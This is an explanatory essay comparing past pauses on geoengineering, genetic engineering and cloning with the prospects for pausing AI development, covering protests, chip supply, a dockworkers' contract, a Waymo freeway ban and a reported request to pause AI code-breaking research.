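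Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics and was once married to He Jiankui, has since started a new company, Origin Genomics. She said Manhattan Genomics ended over a "co-founder conflict" (Undark, 2026). In its launch announcement, Origin calls that ending a "constructive conclusion" and promises to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. Kleeman's (2026) profile, *‘There is no way to stop this’*, quotes Tie in its headline. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin was still testing its technology on cells in September 2026.

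Preventive, in San Francisco, has more money. Business Standard (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had about $30 million in funding and that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI. Its executives had reportedly said in private that they had found an interested couple. According to KQED, the founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe. Neither company is known to have started a pregnancy.

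American law is one reason. Since late 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Companies need the agency's permission for a trial, so they have no way to get one approved. According to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Jewish World Review, privately funded editing in the laboratory is not banned, so the companies can lawfully do everything up to the pregnancy. The prohibition is a clause in the yearly budget law, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

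Another reason is that the method isn't ready. Base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, often works better than the CRISPR method He Jiankui used. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported in June that researchers had used base editing in work that may make engineering embryos possible. But a clinic can test only a few cells from an embryo, because testing all of them would destroy it, so it can't rule out that some untested cells have the wrong edit or none. Scientists at a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 described this as a major unsolved problem.

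### Who wanted it, who could forbid it and what crossed borders

Seed companies and many farmers wanted engineered crops, but European shoppers gave up little by refusing them, since the only benefit to shoppers was a slightly lower price on a few products. Edited embryos could matter a great deal to a few families, but most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a three in four chance of being free of the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. Only the very rare couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease would need heritable editing to have a healthy child of their own.

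Demand would be much larger if editing could make children cleverer or stronger. It can't at present, because hundreds or thousands of genetic variants affect these traits and nobody knows which combination to change. So the restraint on edited babies has not yet been tested against the kind of demand most likely to end it.

Different groups also had the power to stop each technology. A few governments could block crops for the whole EU, and supermarkets could make an approved crop unsellable. Cloning or editing a child requires a clinic, doctors, eggs and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and a regulator can threaten the license of any clinic or doctor that helps. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the volunteers. He needed so many people's cooperation that he had to deceive some of them, which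 is a real obstacle even though it didn't stop him.

European farmers don't grow engineered soybeans, but the EU imports tens of millions of tons of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly engineered, to feed its animals. Shops don't have to label the meat from these animals, and European consumers pay for much of the engineered soy grown in Brazil and Argentina. Europe's restraint also affected other countries. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused engineered American maize as food aid, citing health and the risk to its farm exports to Europe. Hungry Zambians lacked the cheap alternatives to engineered food that Europeans had.

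Couples would likely get around restrictions on embryo editing by travelling to a country that allows it. USC reports that Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be more flexible. South Africa briefly seemed another possibility because its 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing. Its ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. The Pretoria meeting ended without a decision on whether to allow heritable editing.

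Three-person IVF, a related treatment, suggests how this could go. Doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor's egg, which can prevent some inherited diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The United States prohibits it. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, summarized an investigation by the health news site STAT that found clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offering the treatment to foreigners. The ban has kept it out of American clinics, but Americans still travel abroad for it. Editing has no such trade yet, perhaps because it is harder and many more countries prohibit it. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before such a trade develops.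 No international body now has the power to enforce such rules.

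## What the past pauses show about pausing AI and automation

In the geoengineering and genetic engineering cases, scientists postponed experiments and governments withheld approvals, but no developer voluntarily gave up a product that was already earning money. AI companies have such products. The earlier pauses are therefore a guide to AI only to the extent that the reasons each one held also apply to AI.

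| | Stratospheric tests | Recombinant DNA | Virus experiments | Engineered crops in the EU | Cloned children | Edited embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long | Since 2012, with small exceptions | 7 months, nearly 2 years for some work | 2014–2017 | 1998–2004 | Since 1997 | Since 2015 |
| What stopped | University field tests | Two kinds of experiment | US funding for about half of 21 projects | New approvals | Births | Pregnancies |
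| Who enforced it | Hosts, funders and the researchers | Scientists and their funders | White House and NIH | A few governments, helped by supermarkets | National laws | Science academies, then national laws |
| Who could have profited | Nobody in particular | Scientists, through discoveries | Scientists, through discoveries | Seed companies and farmers | Clinics | Clinics and start-ups |
| Substitutes | Emission cuts, levees | Other experiments | Safer virus research | Ordinary crops | Donated eggs or sperm | Embryo testing |
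| Visibility of a breach | High for a fleet, low for one balloon | Low until publication | High for grants, low for private work | High | Low until a birth | Low until a birth |
| Breaches | A few small releases | None known | None proven | No major one | None confirmed | Three children |
| How it ended | It hasn't | Safety rules | A review process | Labeling and tracing rules | It hasn't | It hasn't |

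People held back in all six cases, at least for a while, so the table can't show how often restraint works. It does suggest that weak demand helps, because the pauses that have lasted longest are mostly those where few people badly wanted the product. Engineered crops are the main exception, since large companies were eager to sell them. That makes the crops the closest of the six cases to AI, and also a warning, because Europe's refusal hardly slowed their spread elsewhere.

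The pauses on recombinant DNA and virus experiments ended with agreed procedures. A pause on AI would need a similar end point, such as a test that a new model has to pass. Without an end point, supporters of the pause would be asking for a ban, which is much harder to get.

### Lessons from technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws general lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. The group's list of resisted technologies, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that the world lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives by going without these trials. The list also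 includes engineered crops and human genetic engineering, neither of which the group has investigated.

The group thinks social norms are the most important restraint, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked far more than a fine, because doctors might have refused to work with it again. Scientists have the most influence early, when their field is small and politicians defer to them.

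Regulators also have more incentive to refuse a technology than to approve it. People blame them when a technology they approved goes wrong, give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely hold them responsible for refusing a good one. This explains how an agency can block a technology worth billions for years. The same incentives can lead to deaths, as they may have done with vaccines.

Restraint can also reinforce itself, because the cost of a technology tends to fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 percent, ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth of the original (0.8¹⁰). If opposition stops the industry after three doublings, the price is still about half the original, which then looks like a reason not to build. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power after about 1970. It is much less sure that the same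 would happen with AI, since companies might develop dangerous systems without selling them widely.

AI Impacts is mainly unsure whether any particular person or company had a strong incentive to go ahead in the three cases. Earlier vaccines would have been enormously valuable to the world, but Pfizer could not have collected much of that value. Some of the gains were private, since replacing American coal plants with nuclear ones could have saved tens of billions of dollars a year. But AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, its cases show that people can forgo enormous benefits to society, but they are weaker evidence that companies will forgo enormous profits.

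### How much protest mattered

A researcher who has taken part in AI protests tried to estimate how much protest contributed to past restraint. Each figure is the chance of the outcome with the protests minus the chance without them:

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on approving engineered crops | 30–50 |
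| President Reagan's turn toward a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |

These numbers are subjective guesses based on two to four hours of reading per case. An early version treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, until a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. The order of the list is more believable than the numbers. Protest seems to have mattered most where a university or a few governments could say no.

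One critic replied that AI is different because its companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and because politicians see it as uniquely important to their country's competitiveness. On this view, AI is more like the railroads than like engineered crops. Germany's nuclear policy weakens the point about money. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. It reversed the decision the next year, after the Fukushima disaster and large protests.

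Competitiveness is the more serious objection. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons program and Kazakhstan gave up an arsenal, so governments do sometimes renounce a strategic technology. But Swedish leaders had come to think that a small arsenal might only draw them into a war, and the United States paid to help remove Kazakhstan's weapons. Protesters helped governments that already had reasons to stop. American and Chinese leaders would likewise have to conclude that having AI first would not make them safer, and so far few seem to have.

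### Why AI may be harder to pause

An AI company can sell each improvement as soon as it works, whereas a government that wanted to cool the planet would have to build a fleet of aircraft before it got any benefit. People already use AI widely at home and at work, so a ban would take away something they have, while European shoppers lost little more than cheap tomato purée. The largest technology companies have also committed trillions of dollars to data centers, chips and energy. Their investors expect better models to pay for this, and they would fight a pause harder than Monsanto fought Europe's.

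A taboo like the one that kept climate scientists from discussing geoengineering is also no longer possible, because thousands of people have built careers in AI. And AI may leave less room for failure. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one, so building half as many roughly halves the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint that worked as well as it did for nuclear power wouldn't be enough.

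These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could withdraw the AI people already use, but they are weaker reasons to doubt a pause on training more powerful models. Europe's moratorium stopped new approvals but let in engineered soybeans that the EU had already approved. Under a similar pause on AI, existing models would stay on sale and data centers would keep running them. The pause would still hurt investors, but nobody would have to give up a tool they rely on.

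### Why it may be easier than it looks

Thousands of clinics could in principle implant an edited embryo, but only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models. Training them requires enormous data centers, which are easy to see and use a lot of power. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading chips. Even Amodei thinks control of this supply could delay rivals by a few years.

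But inspectors who can see a data center can't necessarily tell what it is being used for. AI Impacts notes that training a dangerous model and updating a search engine may look alike from outside. Biologists in 1974 needed to publish to benefit from their work, but an AI company can use a powerful model internally for months without telling anyone. Inspectors enforcing a pause would therefore need access to the companies' records or chips, not just satellite photographs.

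A temporary delay can also be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a very powerful AI now would carry a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A three-year pause would reduce the risk to 7.3 percent (10 × 0.9³). With eight billion people alive, that is about 217 million fewer expected deaths. But the pause would also delay the cures that Barnett and colleagues hope for. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting three years would mean 18 million more deaths. On these assumptions, the pause is worthwhile if the initial risk is more than about 0.8 percent.

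The calculation counts only deaths, and its weakest assumption is that safety research would continue at the same pace without new models to study. The 1974 pause gives reason to doubt that, because it produced agreement on precautions but little knowledge of the hazards. Three years might be long enough to get both, but only if somebody paid for the research and set a date to review it.

### Dockworkers and driverless cars

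Some American workers and officials have already restrained automation. In October 2024, dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. Their union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation at any port, according to The Maritime Executive. That December, a month before his inauguration, Donald Trump sided with the union, writing that the money automation saves is "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers" (quoted in Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*).

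The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced in February that nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved a six-year contract, which runs until September 30, 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract rules out full automation but gives ports more freedom than before to bring in new technology, as long as they hire workers when they do. The union's president, Harold Daggett, therefore exaggerated when he said it gave full protection against automation. The law firm Husch Blackwell had described the tentative deal as protecting existing jobs while setting terms for semi-automated cranes. So the dockworkers got a pause on replacing them entirely but accepted new tools, a distinction that Barnett and colleagues think no industry can maintain for long.

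The port operators argued that American ports were falling behind automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. They probably were, but a ship can't unload New Jersey's cargo in Rotterdam. Some cargo could go through Canada or the Pacific ports, but this union's members have to handle most of it, so a strike is expensive and competitors can't easily take over the work. Programmers and translators lack this advantage because a customer can get the same work within minutes from another country, or from a machine there.

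On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a ride-hailing company, from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also restricted its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

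The department acted before anyone was hurt, much as AI Impacts would expect of officials who fear blame for approving too much. It could because Waymo needs a permit and other drivers film its mistakes. The case shows that a government can stop part of an automated service that is already on sale. But Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car, so the order limits use and does much less to slow development. The dockworkers' contract also does more to limit use than development, because it binds the ports and not the firms that design cranes.

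The two restraints show that people can delay full automation in one occupation or on one type of road without first reaching a worldwide agreement. Neither would satisfy someone who fears that AI itself will get out of control.

### Building a ban on anger at job losses

If workers could win a pause in one industry, workers across industries might together win a much larger one. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose using anger at job losses to build support for an international ban on research into the most advanced AI. They offer this as an alternative to a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings. A serious accident may never happen, or may happen too late, and companies can dismiss a small one as a fault they have fixed. Mass unemployment is harder to explain away, and it would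 draw support from unions and small businesses that pay little attention to AI safety.

The plan depends on rapid job losses. If the losses come slowly, Sterri and Skjelbred argue, some workers will find new jobs, governments will calm others with concessions, and many of the rest will blame themselves for failing to retrain. They draw the uncomfortable conclusion that people who want a ban might, for now, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

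They admit that this is ethically dubious and could go badly wrong. Sudden unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, make countries less willing to cooperate, and leave a larger number of skilled people angry enough to misuse AI. Workers are also unlikely to trust organizers who helped put them out of work. Some supporters of the plan would therefore have to speed up automation while others organized against it, and the arrangement would probably fail if it became public.

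The dockworkers are evidence against the plan. They were well organized and angry about automation, but they used their power to protect their own jobs and raise their wages. They had no reason to demand an end to crane research. Other unions would probably accept similar terms, and Sterri and Skjelbred fear such concessions would weaken the movement. Europe's campaign against engineered crops is a better precedent for a broad coalition, and it succeeded without anyone first making the crops more harmful.

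Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for more powerful models only if earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. By late 2026 their answer looked doubtful, because models that the public had never used were already finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

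### The request to pause code-breaking research

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed those weaknesses in a joint statement on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

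According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration reportedly asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has since disputed the reports and says it isn't slowing AI.

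In the joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They also observed that "American labs are not the only research labs," and cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, arguing that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

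She is surely right that others will find these weaknesses eventually. Two companies found them independently within months, which is good evidence that no single laboratory was essential, but weaker evidence about how soon a rival with less powerful models would find them. The fear of theft also changes the argument. A country that steals the work gets the results sooner than it would have alone, so "someone else will do it anyway" is a poor reason to continue if continuing helps them do it.

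The value of a pause depends on how long defenders need. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs four years to replace its encryption without a warning and two years with one, while a hostile government would find the weaknesses by itself in three. If the country does no research, it gets no warning and is exposed for a year. If it does the research and issues a warning, it finishes in time unless the rival steals the work. If the chance of theft is 30 percent and a thief could use the work after one year, the average exposure is 0.3 years, so looking for the weaknesses is worth the risk. Once the warning is out, however, turning the weaknesses into a working attack gives a thief more to steal and does little to speed up the defenders.

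Goldwasser's best reply is that the replacements need testing too. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some kinds of lattice-based cryptography, one of the main foundations of the newer systems. The attack would take astronomical resources, but people about to move the world's banking to new mathematics should want to know its flaws. A narrow pause could exempt that research, just as Berg's letter exempted most genetic research.

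Berg's group made its promise in public, but the request to the AI companies was private, and outsiders cannot tell which of them complied. If any of them did stop, their restraint gave China no reason to hold back, because China could not see it. The case shows that an American official who wants to slow a dangerous line of AI research may need to persuade only three companies, an approach that could not have worked with fertility clinics.

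### Who would have to agree

*Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts*, from gentic news, reports that both companies have used strategy posts to raise the idea of a broader slowdown, but only one that countries coordinate globally, by methods that nobody has yet identified. It is reasonable for a company to say that it will stop if everyone else does, but every company and country can easily say this, and none of them has to act until somebody works out how to check whether the others have stopped.

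Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," without saying what those would be. They have not announced a pause. Even an agreement on paper might change little, as with the biodiversity treaty's moratorium on geoengineering.

Europe's halt on engineered crops needed the agreement of only five governments. A few governments, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, have similar power over advanced chips. They could not switch off the chips that companies already own, and China is building its own chip industry, so they could slow the most advanced AI but probably not stop it. The United States would have to take part, and it is home to most of the companies that would lose money.
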